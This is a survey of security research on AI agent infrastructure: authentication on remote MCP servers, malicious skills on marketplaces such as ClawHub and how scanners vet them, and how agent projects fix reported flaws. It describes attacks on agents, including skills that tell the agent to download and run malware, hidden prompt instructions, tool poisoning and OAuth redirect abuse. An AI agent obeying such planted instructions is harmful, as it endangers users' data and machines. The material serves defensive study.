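In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (May 2026), Zhou, Zhang and colleagues contacted running servers without credentials to see which ones strangers could use, which Kraishan's scan of code could not show. About four in ten of the servers they found required no credentials, although many of these were probably tests or demonstrations.

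### Static keys and delegated login

Suppose the email assistant's mailbox server runs on a remote machine. The simplest way to keep strangers out is a static key, a secret string that the operator gives to the user. The assistant sends the key with every request, and the server checks it. Anyone who gets a copy can use it until the operator changes it. If several people share one key, the server can't tell them apart.

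OAuth, a widely used standard for delegated login, uses a temporary token that the user approves in a browser. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. The assistant sends a request without credentials. The server refuses it and returns directions to its authorization server, the service that handles logins.
2. The assistant identifies itself to the authorization server and opens a login page in the user's browser.
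3. The user logs in and approves the access.
4. The authorization server sends the browser back to the assistant's return address with a short-lived code.
5. The assistant exchanges the code for an access token and attaches the token to its later requests.

The assistant never needs the user's password, and the token may cover only part of the account, such as reading mail. A check called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) protects the code in step 4. The assistant generates a random secret, sends only a scrambled version of it with the login request, and sends the original in step 5. If the authorization server enforces the check, a thief who has only the code can't complete the exchange.

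Step 2 is awkward because the authorization server often has no record of the assistant. One solution is dynamic client registration, which lets any program register itself automatically and supply its own return address. This saves users from registering by hand, but the most common flaw Zhou and colleagues found was in this process.

### What the protocol has required since 2024

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has never required servers to ask for credentials. The protocol's *Overview* (2024), part of its first version, left authentication out of the core rules and allowed clients and servers to agree on their own methods.

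The MCP specification gained an authorization framework based on OAuth 2.1 in March 2025, according to its list of changes (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Authorization, the specification's term for the whole authentication process, is optional (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Web-based implementations that support it "should" follow the new rules, and those that follow them "must" use OAuth 2.1.

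This wording helps explain why two studies of live servers describe the standard differently. Zhou and colleagues call OAuth 2.1 mandatory for web-based authentication from March 2025, while *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) calls OAuth optional. Padilla's description is closer to the text. Developers must use OAuth 2.1 only if they choose to follow the authorization rules, so a remote server that requires no authentication breaks none of them. Skipping authentication is sensible for a server that only returns public weather data, but the rules also allow it for one that holds private mail.

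Later versions changed how the login works and left it optional:

- **June 2025.** Authorization stayed optional in Model Context Protocol (2025). According to Zhou and colleagues, this version introduced a standard way for clients to find a server's authorization server, and required servers to check that a token was meant for them.
- **November 2025.** In Model Context Protocol (2025), the maintainers recommended that a client identify itself through a document at its own web address. They downgraded dynamic registration from recommended to permitted.
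- **July 2026.** The maintainers deprecated dynamic registration, and Model Context Protocol plans to remove it in a future version. Clients must now check which authorization server a login response came from, if the response identifies one.

Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) counts the July version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) as the fifth release. In October, authorization was still optional in the protocol's draft of the next release.

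### Four in ten servers without credentials

Zhou and colleagues searched for text typical of MCP on FOFA and Shodan, search engines that index machines connected to the internet, and found 28,715 candidate addresses. They sent each address `initialize`, the message that opened an MCP connection at the time, and kept the 7,973 that returned a valid reply. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these by hand and found one that was not an MCP server.

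| Credentials demanded | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| Static token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |

These shares are approximate. The researchers counted every combination of internet address and port as a separate server, so a service running on several machines counts several times. When they later examined 1,118 of the OAuth servers, 387 (35%) duplicated others. They report no such check for the other two groups, so removing all duplicates could raise or lower the 40.55%. Another 32 of the 1,118 advertised OAuth but required no login. The confirmation step may also have dropped servers that reject unauthenticated requests before sending anything recognisable as MCP, which would overstate the share of open servers.

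The researchers also examined a random sample of the open servers. Most of those sampled were tests or demonstrations and did not appear to hold sensitive data. The paper does not give the sample size, so readers cannot calculate what share of open servers put real data at risk.

One of them was a customer-management server that its owner had meant for internal use. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with customers' names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. The 40.55% therefore includes both servers with serious leaks and servers with nothing to protect.

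### Why only 119 OAuth servers were tested

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the logins were secure, but on only 119 of the 2,428 OAuth servers.

| Step | Servers left |
|---|---|
| Servers with OAuth | 2,428 |
| Kept those advertising dynamic client registration | 1,118 |
| Removed 387 duplicates | 731 |
| Removed 32 that needed no login | 699 |
| Removed 573 the researchers could not test | 126 |
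| Removed 7 that skipped the user's part of the login | 119 |

The first cut removed servers that required registration by hand, because registering with each one would have taken too long. Of the 573 untestable servers, 316 had strict company access controls, 207 failed to connect or run properly, and 50 did not support dynamic registration after all.

The researchers connected to the remaining servers through a coding assistant, recorded the login traffic and ran a program that looked for nine kinds of flaw. It raised 379 alerts, and they confirmed 325 by hand. Every one of the 119 servers had at least one confirmed flaw. The most common kinds were:

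- accepting any return address from an anonymous program that registers itself (114 servers, 95.8%);
- allowing a login with PKCE missing or weakened (81 servers, 68.1%);
- asking for the user's consent without showing the return address (72 servers, 60.5%);
- failing to check the return address properly against the registered one (28 servers, 23.5%).

Each of the other five kinds affected at most 12 servers. The paper's counts for the nine kinds add up to 335, ten more than its stated total, so at least one of these figures is slightly wrong.

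A stranger could exploit the first flaw on the list by registering their own return address and sending the email assistant's user a deceptive login link. If the user approved the login, the code would go to the stranger, who could exchange it for access to the mailbox server. A flawed login may still be much better than none, because this attack needs the victim's cooperation, whereas anyone can use an open server.

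The result for the 119 servers cannot be generalised to the other 2,309 OAuth servers, because the selection favoured the most common flaw. More than half of the OAuth servers did not advertise dynamic registration, and a server without dynamic registration cannot have a flaw in it. The 316 servers with strict company controls were probably better protected than average. Zhou and colleagues limit their percentages to the 119, but they later note that all 1,118 servers advertised registration and cite this as evidence that developers often choose it by default. They had selected those servers for that feature, which 46.0% of the OAuth servers advertised.

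Of the 119 servers, 102 (85.7%) had a flaw in PKCE or the consent page, so dynamic registration does not account for all the weaknesses. Having at least one weakness is normal for OAuth, though. *OAuch* (Philippaerts, Preuveneers and Joosen, 2022), which Zhou and colleagues cite, found that 97 of 100 OAuth providers left at least one known threat unaddressed. Attempts to weaken PKCE succeeded against 43% of the providers that supported it, compared with 68.1% of the MCP servers. The samples are too different for a strict comparison, but PKCE may be a particular weakness of MCP servers.

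### A smaller survey that called the tools

Padilla, an independent researcher, found fewer servers but tested them more deeply. Padilla searched eleven sources, including package registries, MCP directories and internet-scanning services, four times between July 15 and July 24, 2026. Padilla confirmed 640 different servers and tested 414 of them with a program that also called their tools.

Of the 414 servers, 380 (91.8%) did not use OAuth. Some of these used static keys, so not all 380 were open, although Padilla's discussion calls the whole group unauthenticated. The figure also partly reflects the method, because Padilla confirmed a server only if it completed the opening exchange without credentials, and excluded those that answered with an authentication error. The MCP rules for OAuth require clients to send a token with every request, so a server that enforced this would have been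 excluded.

The third run gives a better measure of openness: 106 of the 464 confirmed servers (22.8%) allowed tool calls without any credentials. This share would have been even lower if the denominator had included the servers that refused the opening exchange.

The tests led to 68 vulnerabilities that Padilla confirmed by hand and reported to the software's maintainers. They included:

- tool inputs that could run as database commands;
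- requests that could make a server contact addresses on its private network;
- inputs that became part of a model's standing instructions;
- file paths that led outside the permitted folder.

Requiring a login would not remove these flaws, but fewer people could exploit them. The paper does not report how many servers the 68 came from, so a rate cannot be calculated.

The program's unconfirmed findings are weaker evidence. It flagged tool poisoning on 47 of the 414 servers (11.4%), twice the highest rate from the code scans, but Padilla has not measured how many of its flags are correct, and one of its tests only searches tool descriptions for suspicious phrases. The survey also counted 687 tools that, judging by their names and descriptions, could run system commands on servers that required no credentials. One server can offer many such tools.

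The two studies explain the gaps in authentication differently. Padilla attributes them to defaults. MCP began with local servers, which the operating system keeps separate from the network, and the usual tools for building remote servers do not turn on login by default. Zhou and colleagues put more weight on how quickly the rules changed, which left developers with logins that worked but lacked important checks. Both explanations are plausible because they apply to different problems. A safer default would mainly help servers with no login, while the 119 tested servers already had one and needed stricter checks.

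### Servers that disappear

Between July 21 and July 24, 193 of the 464 servers (41.6%) in Padilla's third run stopped answering as MCP servers. Padilla's explanations include temporary previews on hosting platforms, automated test runs and developers' laptops going offline.

Some of this turnover probably comes from the scan, which counted a server as gone after a single failed run, even if the server was only restarting. The number of confirmed servers rose from 140 to 464 between the second and third runs, while the list of candidates grew by only 13%. The population of servers is unlikely to have tripled in three days. Padilla's totals imply that 151 servers from the first two runs, at least 71% of those found, appeared in neither of the last two. Either servers disappear even faster than 41.6% in three days, or the scan often misses ones that are still running. Contacting each missing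 server several times over the following week would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

Short-lived servers can distort an authentication rate even if every measurement is correct. Suppose 100 permanent servers all require a login, and ten open demonstration servers run for one day each before new ones replace them. A scan on any single day would find that 9% of servers are open (10 of 110). Pooling daily scans over 30 days would give 75% (300 of 400), because the total would include every server that ran during the month rather than only those running at one time. Padilla's 640 servers are a pooled total of this kind, whereas the 22.8% comes from a single run.

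Repeating either study now would require a new probe. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the protocol's July 28 version removed the `initialize` exchange that both studies used to recognise servers, and a session label that Zhou and colleagues used as a search term. Servers must instead support the `server/discover` request. A survey that sent only `initialize` could miss updated servers, which may well be better maintained than the rest.

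### What probing misses and what it can damage

The published rates describe the servers that outsiders can find most easily, because neither study could examine local servers or those on private networks. Zhou and colleagues add that servers behind firewalls or content delivery networks may be missing from the search engines they used. Padilla cites a May 2026 count by the internet-scanning company Censys, which found more than 21,000 public MCP addresses, about 33 times the number in Padilla's survey. Padilla also accepts that local servers may outnumber public ones.

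Live tests also run on other people's systems, usually without their permission. Listing a server's tools carries little risk, but calling a tool could send a message or delete a file. Since March 2025, developers have been able to label tools as read-only or destructive, but testers have to trust that the labels are right. Even a test input meant only to read from a database could change it if the tool puts that input into a command that modifies data.

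Padilla guarded against this by using harmless or controlled inputs, leaving out anything designed to overload a server, limiting simultaneous connections and keeping no user data. Zhou and colleagues used their own accounts for the login tests and stopped before taking over anyone else's. They used a controlled environment when they wanted to show the full effect of an attack. They too reported their findings to the affected companies.

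Padilla's justification is partly that every tested server was publicly reachable without authentication. This is weak because a missing login may be an accident. The customer-management server was also publicly reachable, though its owner had not meant to give the public access. Padilla also published the testing program while 49 of the 68 reports were still confidential. Operators can use the program to check their own servers, but it also lets attackers look for the same kinds of flaw.

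A survey that only measures authentication can avoid most of these risks by requesting nothing beyond the tool list. However, some servers may show the list to anyone and require credentials only for tool calls, and this method would wrongly count them as open.

Researchers can look for flaws in MCP tools by testing copies rather than live servers. Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, describe their analysis as internet-scale but contacted no live servers. Between April and July 2025 they collected 17,972 project records from GitHub and four MCP marketplaces and reduced these to 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools. They then used language models and conventional code analysis to search the code for ways to misuse the tools.

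The search produced 27,123 reports, mostly about weak access control or inputs that could run as commands. Of these reports, 8,422 (31%) involved a chain of tools that each seem safe on their own. For example, one tool may save a file whose contents a second tool later uses without checking them.

To find out how many reports were real, the researchers sampled 100 servers, which had 150 reports, and tried to reproduce each report on an isolated machine. They confirmed 124 (83%), including 19 of the 20 that involved chains. Those 19 came from nine servers, or 9% of the sample, with a margin of error from roughly 5% to 16%. The true share is probably higher, because running the program without its filters led to 44 more confirmed flaws in the same sample, eight of them chains, but also produced many more false alarms.

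Zha and colleagues warn that the 27,123 reports do not measure how common vulnerabilities are. Multiplying them by the sample's 83% precision would not fix this, because the full collection had 2.7 reports per server and the sample had 1.5. Chains also made up 31% of all reports but 13% of those in the sample, so the same precision may not hold for the rest. Testing copies of the servers put no operator's data at risk, but it could not show which vulnerable servers were running behind a login.

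## Skill marketplaces and the scanners that vet them

MCP servers give an agent new tools, while skills give it new instructions. Marketplaces screen skills with automated scanners, which flag between 3.79% and 41.93% of them, depending on the scanner and the marketplace. Researchers who ran suspicious skills or read them in full confirmed that only 0.1% to 0.2% of the skills in two large collections were malicious, though both counts miss some attacks.

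### Whose permissions a skill uses

A skill's description and instructions are in its main file, `SKILL.md`. Most skills contain little else. Liu and colleagues found scripts in only 11.5% of the skills they collected in December 2025.

To install a skill, a user copies its folder to a place where the agent looks for skills. The skill works with whatever access the agent already has, rather than permissions of its own. If an email assistant can open a folder of passwords, a skill for tidying the inbox can open it too.

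### How three marketplaces host and check skills

Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, compared three marketplaces in March 2026.

| | ClawHub | Skills.sh | SkillsDirectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where users get the files | From ClawHub | From GitHub | Mainly from GitHub |
| How a skill gets listed | The publisher signs in with a GitHub account | Automatically, after someone downloads it with the marketplace's command-line tool | The publisher signs in with a GitHub account |
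| Checks | VirusTotal and a language-model scanner | Scanners from several outside companies | Moderation and more than 50 fixed rules |
| Skills listed | 18,412 | 86,800 | 36,109 |

A marketplace that only links to GitHub doesn't control what users download. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills on Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory that pointed to seven abandoned repositories. An outsider could have registered the old account names and replaced the files. The same was possible with some MCP registry listings. One of the skills had 2,032 downloads, but the median was 25. ClawHub reduces this risk by distributing its own copies.

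ClawHub's checks are the best documented. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that three scanners examine each skill. A language model then combines their findings with information about the skill's origin and classifies the skill as clean, suspicious or malicious. Each scanner had covered about 98% of the 67,453 skills in a snapshot from May 31, 2026, so automated scanning is close to universal on ClawHub. Digital signatures for skills are still a proposal.

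The researchers work for the OpenClaw Foundation, whose projects include ClawHub, and for NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners. They say the checks run before publication. However, in *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) found that ClawHub's public documentation describes no mandatory review before publication. The documentation may be out of date, or some skills may appear before their checks finish, since VirusTotal's scans run asynchronously.

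### What the 26.1% figure includes

Liu and colleagues analysed 31,132 skills from two other marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp.com. They used fixed patterns and ready-made language-model filters to pick out 12,847 candidates, then used a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to assess each one in context. They flagged 8,126 skills, or 26.1% of the total, as having at least one of 14 vulnerability patterns.

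Their definition of a vulnerability covers deliberate attacks, careless code, and patterns that could enable harm even if the skill's author meant none. They gave each pattern a severity level in advance and classified each skill by the most severe pattern it contained.

| Severity | Examples | Share of all skills |
|---|---|---|
| High | Hidden instructions, disguised code, collecting access keys | 5.2% |
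| Medium | Sending data to an outside address, running commands as administrator | 8.1% |
| Low | Installing outside code without a fixed version, requesting excessive permissions | 12.8% |

Almost half of the flagged skills have only low-severity patterns. Prompt injection patterns, such as an instruction hidden in a comment, appeared in 0.7% of skills, although they are among the hardest to detect.

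Liu and colleagues say the high-severity patterns strongly suggest malicious intent, but their manual review gives less support for this. Among the 87 skills they considered most dangerous, they found clear signs of malice in 23 (26.4%). At that rate, about 430 of the 1,619 high-severity skills would be malicious, or 1.4% of the collection. The true figure could be lower, because the 87 were the worst cases, or higher, because many of the other 64 were ambiguous rather than harmless.

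To test the detector, two researchers labelled 200 skills without seeing its results. Its precision was 86.7% and its recall 82.5%. The paper gives margins of error of about five percentage points for both, which are too narrow because they appear to be based on all 200 skills. Precision depends only on the 60 skills that the detector flagged, and recall only on the 63 that were vulnerable. With those sample sizes, precision could be from 76% to 93% and recall from 71% to 90%.

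The detector's false alarms and missed cases nearly cancel out, so correcting for both raises the rate only from 26.1% to 26.5%. In the MCP registry scan, correcting for false alarms alone cut the rate by about a third. The small change in the skills rate shows that the detector follows the definition fairly well, but it doesn't show that a quarter of skills are dangerous.

The vulnerability rate a survey reports can depend heavily on how it treats outside code. Liu and colleagues found supply-chain patterns of any kind, including dependencies without a fixed version, in 7.4% of skills. Pandey and colleagues found at least one dependency without a fixed version in 2,830 of 6,309 skills, or 45%. The collections differ, but a survey that counted every such dependency as a vulnerability could easily report a rate well above 26.1%.

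### Scanners that flag different skills

Holzbauer and colleagues gathered 238,180 distinct skills from the three marketplaces and GitHub. They ran two scanners, Cisco's Skill Scanner and a prompt for the language model GPT-5.3, and compared the results with those of the marketplaces' own scans.

| Scanner | Skills failed on ClawHub | Skills failed on Skills.sh |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw scanner | 41.93% | not used |
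| GPT-5.3 prompt | 38.8% | 27.28% |
| VirusTotal | 36.20% | not used |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | 16.74% | 14.04% |
| Agent Trust Hub | not used | 13.76% |
| Snyk | not used | 7.69% |
| Socket | not used | 3.79% |

Scanners disagree even on the same skills, so the different sets they often examined do not explain the whole range. Five scanners examined the same 27,111 skills on Skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them (31%), but 6,032 of those were flagged by only one. All five flagged 33 (0.12%). The reported rate therefore depends on how many scanners must flag a skill for it to count.

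Koc and colleagues found a similar pattern on ClawHub, where at least one of three scanners flagged 52.8% of skills, but all three flagged 0.69%. After correcting for chance, agreement between any two scanners was at most 0.08 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

They attribute the disagreement to what each scanner examines. VirusTotal passes files through about 70 antivirus engines, which mainly look for known malware. A second scanner searches for risky patterns in code and text. NVIDIA's SkillSpector assesses whether a skill's instructions and declared capabilities could give an agent too much power. It gave a risk score of 100 to a skill that openly copies the user's meeting notes to local files, compared with an average of 22 for clean skills. ClawHub's final verdict on the skill was "clean". The high score reflected the access a user would grant the skill, rather than any wrongdoing.

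The explanation also fits the 206 skills that ClawHub judged malicious, of which VirusTotal flagged 150 and SkillSpector only 14. However, SkillSpector had no usable result for 1,247 skills in the collection, which the researchers counted as unflagged. They do not report how many of the 206 were among these, so SkillSpector may have cleared fewer than the remaining 192.

Holzbauer and colleagues describe 46.8% of ClawHub's skills in March as classified malicious. In the May snapshot, ClawHub rated only 0.3% malicious and 37.8% suspicious, which means that a user should review the skill before trusting it. If the labels had a similar meaning in March, most of the 46.8% were skills flagged for review, not skills judged malicious.

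Even the same scanner can produce very different failure rates. VirusTotal failed 36.20% of the ClawHub skills in the March study but only 7.75% in the May snapshot. The marketplace more than tripled in size between the two, and the two research groups may have converted VirusTotal's results into "pass" and "fail" differently.

### Counting repositories instead of skills

One repository can hold many skills. Holzbauer and colleagues show the effect of counting a whole repository as malicious if a marketplace scanner flagged any skill in it.

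| On Skills.sh | Skills flagged | Repositories with a flagged skill |
|---|---|---|
| All | 19.29% | 45.89% |
| Over 1,000 stars | 21.44% | 50.76% |
| Over 1,000 installs | 16.16% | 61.40% |

Both columns use the same scan results. If each skill independently had a 19.29% chance of being flagged, a repository with three skills would have a 47% chance of at least one flag, and a repository with ten would have an 88% chance. The repositories in this comparison held about seven skills on average. The observed share of repositories with at least one flag, 45.89%, is lower than that average would suggest, probably because many repositories hold only one or two skills and flagged skills tend to be in the same repositories.

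Skills with more than 1,000 installs are flagged less often than average, but under this rule the repositories that contain them are flagged more often, presumably because those repositories tend to hold more skills.

### Comparing a flagged skill with its repository

A skill that reads a mailbox's access key may look alarming on its own but ordinary in an email program's repository. Holzbauer and colleagues therefore checked whether flagged skills fit the projects that contained them.

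The researchers started with 8,153 pairs of a skill and a repository in which both the Cisco scanner and GPT-5.3 had flagged the skill as high-risk. They removed ClawHub skills, which had no GitHub repository to compare, and skills stored at the top level of a repository. They then drew 3,000 of the remaining pairs at random and successfully copied the repository for 2,887. A language model read excerpts from the skill, the project's documentation and up to three other files. It assessed whether the skill matched the project and whether the project itself looked malicious.

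Only 15 of the 2,887 pairs (0.52%) remained suspicious. This is a share of flagged cases, although the paper's abstract could suggest it is a share of all skills. It cannot be used to estimate the rate for the whole ecosystem, because the check left out every harmful skill that either scanner had missed.

The check may also have cleared some malicious skills. A pair stayed among the 15 only if its repository looked suspicious, so a malicious skill in an otherwise ordinary project could pass. An attacker could also write a repository to match the skill, for example by surrounding a malicious inbox skill with a plausible email program and helpful documentation, and the model would read only a few hundred lines. Holzbauer and colleagues acknowledge that a sophisticated attacker could do this.

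For the manual validation, two reviewers drew 20 repositories from the flagged set and judged all 18 that were still available to be benign. If 15% of the flagged repositories were malicious, a random sample of 18 would still contain none about 5% of the time. The result is therefore compatible with a rate nearly 30 times the 0.52%. It suggests that most flags were false alarms, but the sample is too small to confirm how few were real.

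### Skills confirmed as malicious

Running a skill can give stronger evidence than reading it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills and used code patterns and a language model to select 4,287 suspicious ones. They ran these in isolated containers with fake access keys as bait, and recorded network connections and changes to files. Two researchers reviewed the 762 skills that behaved suspiciously and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the collection. One was a calculator whose script gave an attacker remote control of the user's computer. One actor produced 54.1% of the malicious skills, mostly by imitating well-known brands. The marketplaces removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

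The 0.16% malicious share is a minimum. The researchers never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern, and they stopped each test after 60 seconds. They also reread 413 of the 4,130 suspicious skills they had not confirmed and found attacks that the tests had missed in 1.9%, which suggests about 80 among all 4,130. Another 93.2% of the reread skills contained "dormant triggers" that the tests had not activated. The paper is unclear about whether these were hostile. If all of them were, and the same rate held across the 4,130, the malicious share would be about 4%.

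Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, searched 134,934 skills from three marketplaces. A small model identified the passages in each skill that most influenced how it read the text, and a larger model judged the top five. Two researchers then read 359 flagged skills in full:

- 131 were malicious, including 82 that posed as ordinary tools;
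- 80 were offensive security tools, which may have legitimate uses;
- 27 were false alarms;
- 121 remained disputed.

The confirmed cases make up 0.10% of the collection. This is a minimum, because the detector caught only 11 of 21 attacks when the researchers tested it on skills with planted instructions. The reported precision of 83% counts only malicious skills and false alarms, and excludes disputed cases and security tools. Of the 131 malicious skills, 48 were on ClawHub, so some had got past its checks or stayed available after them.

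Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected the largest set of confirmed cases, 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, in *MalSkillBench*. They started with public reports of attacks, searched for other skills by the same accounts, and recovered deleted files from version histories. This method is good for finding attacks, but it cannot show what share of skills are malicious because it has no defined population to divide by.

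The 703 skills came from 50 accounts, two of which had published 569 of them (81%). The instructions in 607 skills included a fake prerequisite. A skill for Google Workspace, for example, instructed the agent to download and run a program called "openclaw-agent" before doing anything else. Only 12 skills were mainly designed to change the agent's goals, identity or rules. Most of the collection came from a few campaigns that used skills to deliver conventional malware.

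Such campaigns can briefly make up a large share of a young marketplace. Koc and colleagues cite an audit by Koi Research that found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub (12%), a count that later rose to 824. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a March 2026 Cisco estimate that the same campaign made up roughly 20% of the marketplace. But ClawHub listed 18,412 skills by March 9, and 824 is only 4.5% of that. A few accounts, removals, or a wave of harmless new skills can change the malicious share faster than researchers can publish it.

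### How scanners perform on known attacks

Guo, Jia and colleagues also used their collection to test scanners. They added 27 examples from scanners' own test suites and 3,214 malicious skills that a language model had written to cover a wide range of attacks. They included a model-written skill only if a test run produced evidence of the intended attack. For comparison, they used 4,000 of ClawHub's most downloaded skills, which they assumed were benign.

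| Scanner | Detected, all 3,944 malicious skills | Detected, the 703 real ones | Benign skills wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, with a language model | 92.7% | 98.2% | 36.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 74.0% | 15.5% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 77.2% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 87.9% | 0.1% |

VirusTotal had excellent results on the real attacks but poor results on the full collection. Most of the real malicious skills delivered malware, and VirusTotal detected 99.3% of those but only 9.1% of the real skills that stole credentials. Its good result would disappear if attackers changed their methods. Its false-alarm rate also looks better than it should, because the benign skills had already passed ClawHub's screening, which includes VirusTotal.

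The Cisco scanner instead raises too many false alarms. If three skills in a marketplace of 1,000 were malicious, it would probably detect all three but also flag about 365 harmless ones. The false-alarm rate might be lower for ordinary skills than for the popular ones in this test, but a scanner like this can flag many skills even when very few are malicious.

Results also depend on how researchers set up the scanner. Without its language model, Cisco's scanner detected only 35.6% of the full collection. Etteib and colleagues report even lower detection rates. In their test, Cisco's scanner detected 10 of 65 malicious skills (15%) and SkillSpector detected 13 (20%), but the sample favours their own method because it consisted of skills that their detectors had flagged.

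### Permissions that skills request and use

A skill can be dangerous without being malicious, because a hijacked or mistaken agent can misuse whatever access the skill involves. Pandey and colleagues measured that access in 6,309 skills from skillsmp.com and ClawHub in July and August 2026. They left out the most popular and the barely used skills, so their rates do not describe either marketplace as a whole.

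A language model read every file in each skill and listed what the skill appeared able to do. Half appeared able to run shell commands, 35% to read files, 31% to write files, 31% to connect to the network, and 13% to use stored credentials. About 70% had at least one of these or another powerful capability. By comparison, 5.4% were judged malicious or suspicious. About a third of the skills with any sign of a threat were offensive security tools.

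The researchers estimated these capabilities by reading files. When they ran the skills, usually once each, they saw shell commands in only about one in twelve. A single run tests few of the things a skill can do, so the true share is probably higher, but the estimates may also include capabilities that no user would ever trigger.

The skill format has a field called `allowed-tools`, where the skill's author lists tools to pre-approve. In at least one major agent, listing a tool there removes its confirmation prompt but leaves every other tool available, so despite its name, the field doesn't restrict the skill to the listed tools. Such an agent could run commands for the inbox skill without asking if the skill listed `run_command`, and subject to its usual prompts if it didn't.

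Only 770 of the 6,061 skills with readable settings (12.7%) listed any tools. Of these lists, 59% omitted something the skill could apparently do, 39% included something it did not need, some did both, and only 22% matched the skill. The field for listing tools cannot declare access to credentials, so even a careful list can omit what a cautious user would most want to know. The 12.7% cannot serve as an adoption rate for permission scoping, because listing tools does not restrict what a skill can do.

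Metano Labs, which employs three of the five researchers, built the scanner behind these figures, and nobody outside the company has evaluated it. The researchers had not finished reviewing the flagged skills by hand. They read 140 randomly chosen skills that the scanner had judged benign and found no missed threats, which suggests that at most about 2% of such skills are malicious. That check did not test the capability estimates.

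Pandey and colleagues recommend that marketplaces work out each skill's capabilities from its files instead of relying on its author's list. Reviewers could then start with skills that combine risky capabilities, such as the 397 that appeared able to both use credentials and connect to the network. This would help users decide what to install, but restricting an installed skill would still depend on the agent's sandbox, tool settings and approval prompts.

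## How projects fix vulnerabilities once they are reported

Vulnerability records add to surveys of the safeguards in code and running services by showing whether developers add a safeguard after a flaw is reported, and which one. Developers most often add a filter. In the one study that judged whether the fixes worked, about a quarter of the attempted fixes left the flaw exploitable.

### 221 vulnerabilities in 50 popular applications

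In *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications*, Shen, Dai and colleagues (2025) used a GitHub search and two curated lists to find 123 agent applications with at least 1,000 stars, then studied the 50 with the most stars. Those 50 included libraries for building agents, such as LangChain and LlamaIndex. They looked for vulnerabilities in the CVE database, a public catalogue of known flaws, and in the security advisories that projects publish on GitHub. They also searched ordinary GitHub issues, because developers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it.

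The resulting set contains 221 vulnerabilities, with an average severity of 7.9 on the standard ten-point scale. The most common types were code injection (48), access to files outside the permitted folder (39), and faulty authentication or authorization (35). Most could have occurred in any web application, but 82 (37.1%) depended on a component specific to agent software, such as the model or its prompts. In 52 cases, the application passed the model's output to a tool without checking it properly. The email assistant would have this flaw if it ran any command the model wrote.

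Developers fixed or tried to fix 133 of the vulnerabilities within 60 days and another 26 later, with a median time of 11 days. They took no action on the other 62, ignoring or disputing the report in 52 cases and acknowledging a risk in ten.

A developer of Langflow, a tool for building agents, argued that attackers could escape any sandbox, so administrators should not let clients run code at all. LlamaIndex's developers placed responsibility for security on the people who build software with their library. A developer of MetaGPT, which must run the programs it writes in order to test them, replied that "there is always a tradeoff between security and functionality".

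### Filters, warnings and containers

Shen and colleagues sorted the 159 attempted fixes into six strategies. Some fixes combined several, so the counts add up to more than 159.

| Strategy | Times used | Cost or remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering unsafe inputs or outputs | 93 | Cheap to add, but attackers may find a way around it |
| Replacing the risky code | 34 | Developers have to rewrite the feature |
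| Warning users | 25 | The flaw remains |
| Removing the feature | 13 | Users lose it |
| Moving the code to an "experimental" package | 12 | The flaw remains for anyone who installs the package |
| Isolating the code, for example in a container | 2 | Protection depends on how the container is set up |

The fixes closed 104 of the flaws completely and another 12 only if users configured the software correctly. The other 43 (27%) remained exploitable. For 17 of these, the fix relied only on warnings or an experimental package, and for 24 it used a filter that attackers could bypass. The researchers made these judgements by hand and report no measure of agreement between reviewers.

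Filters failed at about the average rate (24 of 93 uses). The type of flaw seems to have mattered more. Fixes failed for 24 of the roughly 52 vulnerabilities in which model output reached a tool unchecked (46%), compared with 19 of the other 169 (11%).

A filter works best where developers can define exactly what to forbid. CrewAI, a library for building agents, had a file-writing tool that could write outside its folder. Its developers changed the tool to check where the file would actually be written and refuse any location outside the folder. *Beyond the Patch* (Garware, 2026) found that a test attack worked on version 1.11.0 but failed on 1.11.1.

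Defining which code is dangerous is much harder. LangChain's PALChain module solved problems by running Python code that the model wrote. After a report in 2023, the developers blocked a list of risky functions. Researchers found a function that was not on the list, the developers added it, and researchers then found another way around the list. A LangChain developer eventually conceded that blocking known bad code could not guarantee safety. Allowing only a short list of safe operations would have been more secure but made the module much less useful. The team moved the module to an experimental package instead.

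With a container, developers don't have to recognise hostile code first. But Shen and colleagues point out that a service with millions of users cannot practically start a new container for every session. Containers also don't suit an agent whose job is to change a real database, and someone still has to decide whether the container gets internet access. Two of the fixes used isolation, whereas about 70% of the 157 popular projects reviewed in 2026 had sandboxes. Developers may add isolation more often as a general feature than in response to a particular report.

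The six strategies don't include approval gates or logging, so the study cannot show how often developers added either in response to a report.

### One flaw in PraisonAI, from report to patch

PraisonAI, an open-source framework for running teams of agents, automatically loaded a file of tools from the current folder at startup. An attacker who could put a file with the right name there, perhaps through a shared code repository, could run code on the user's machine before the agent did anything.

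OSV's *CVE-2026-40156* (2026), an April 10 entry in a public vulnerability database, lists PraisonAI's automatic loading of local tools as fixed in version 4.5.128. Four days later, OSV's *CVE-2026-40287* (2026) described the same automatic loading in versions up to 4.5.138, so the first fix cannot have blocked every way of triggering it. The developers then added a setting, off by default, that the operator must turn on before PraisonAI loads local tools.

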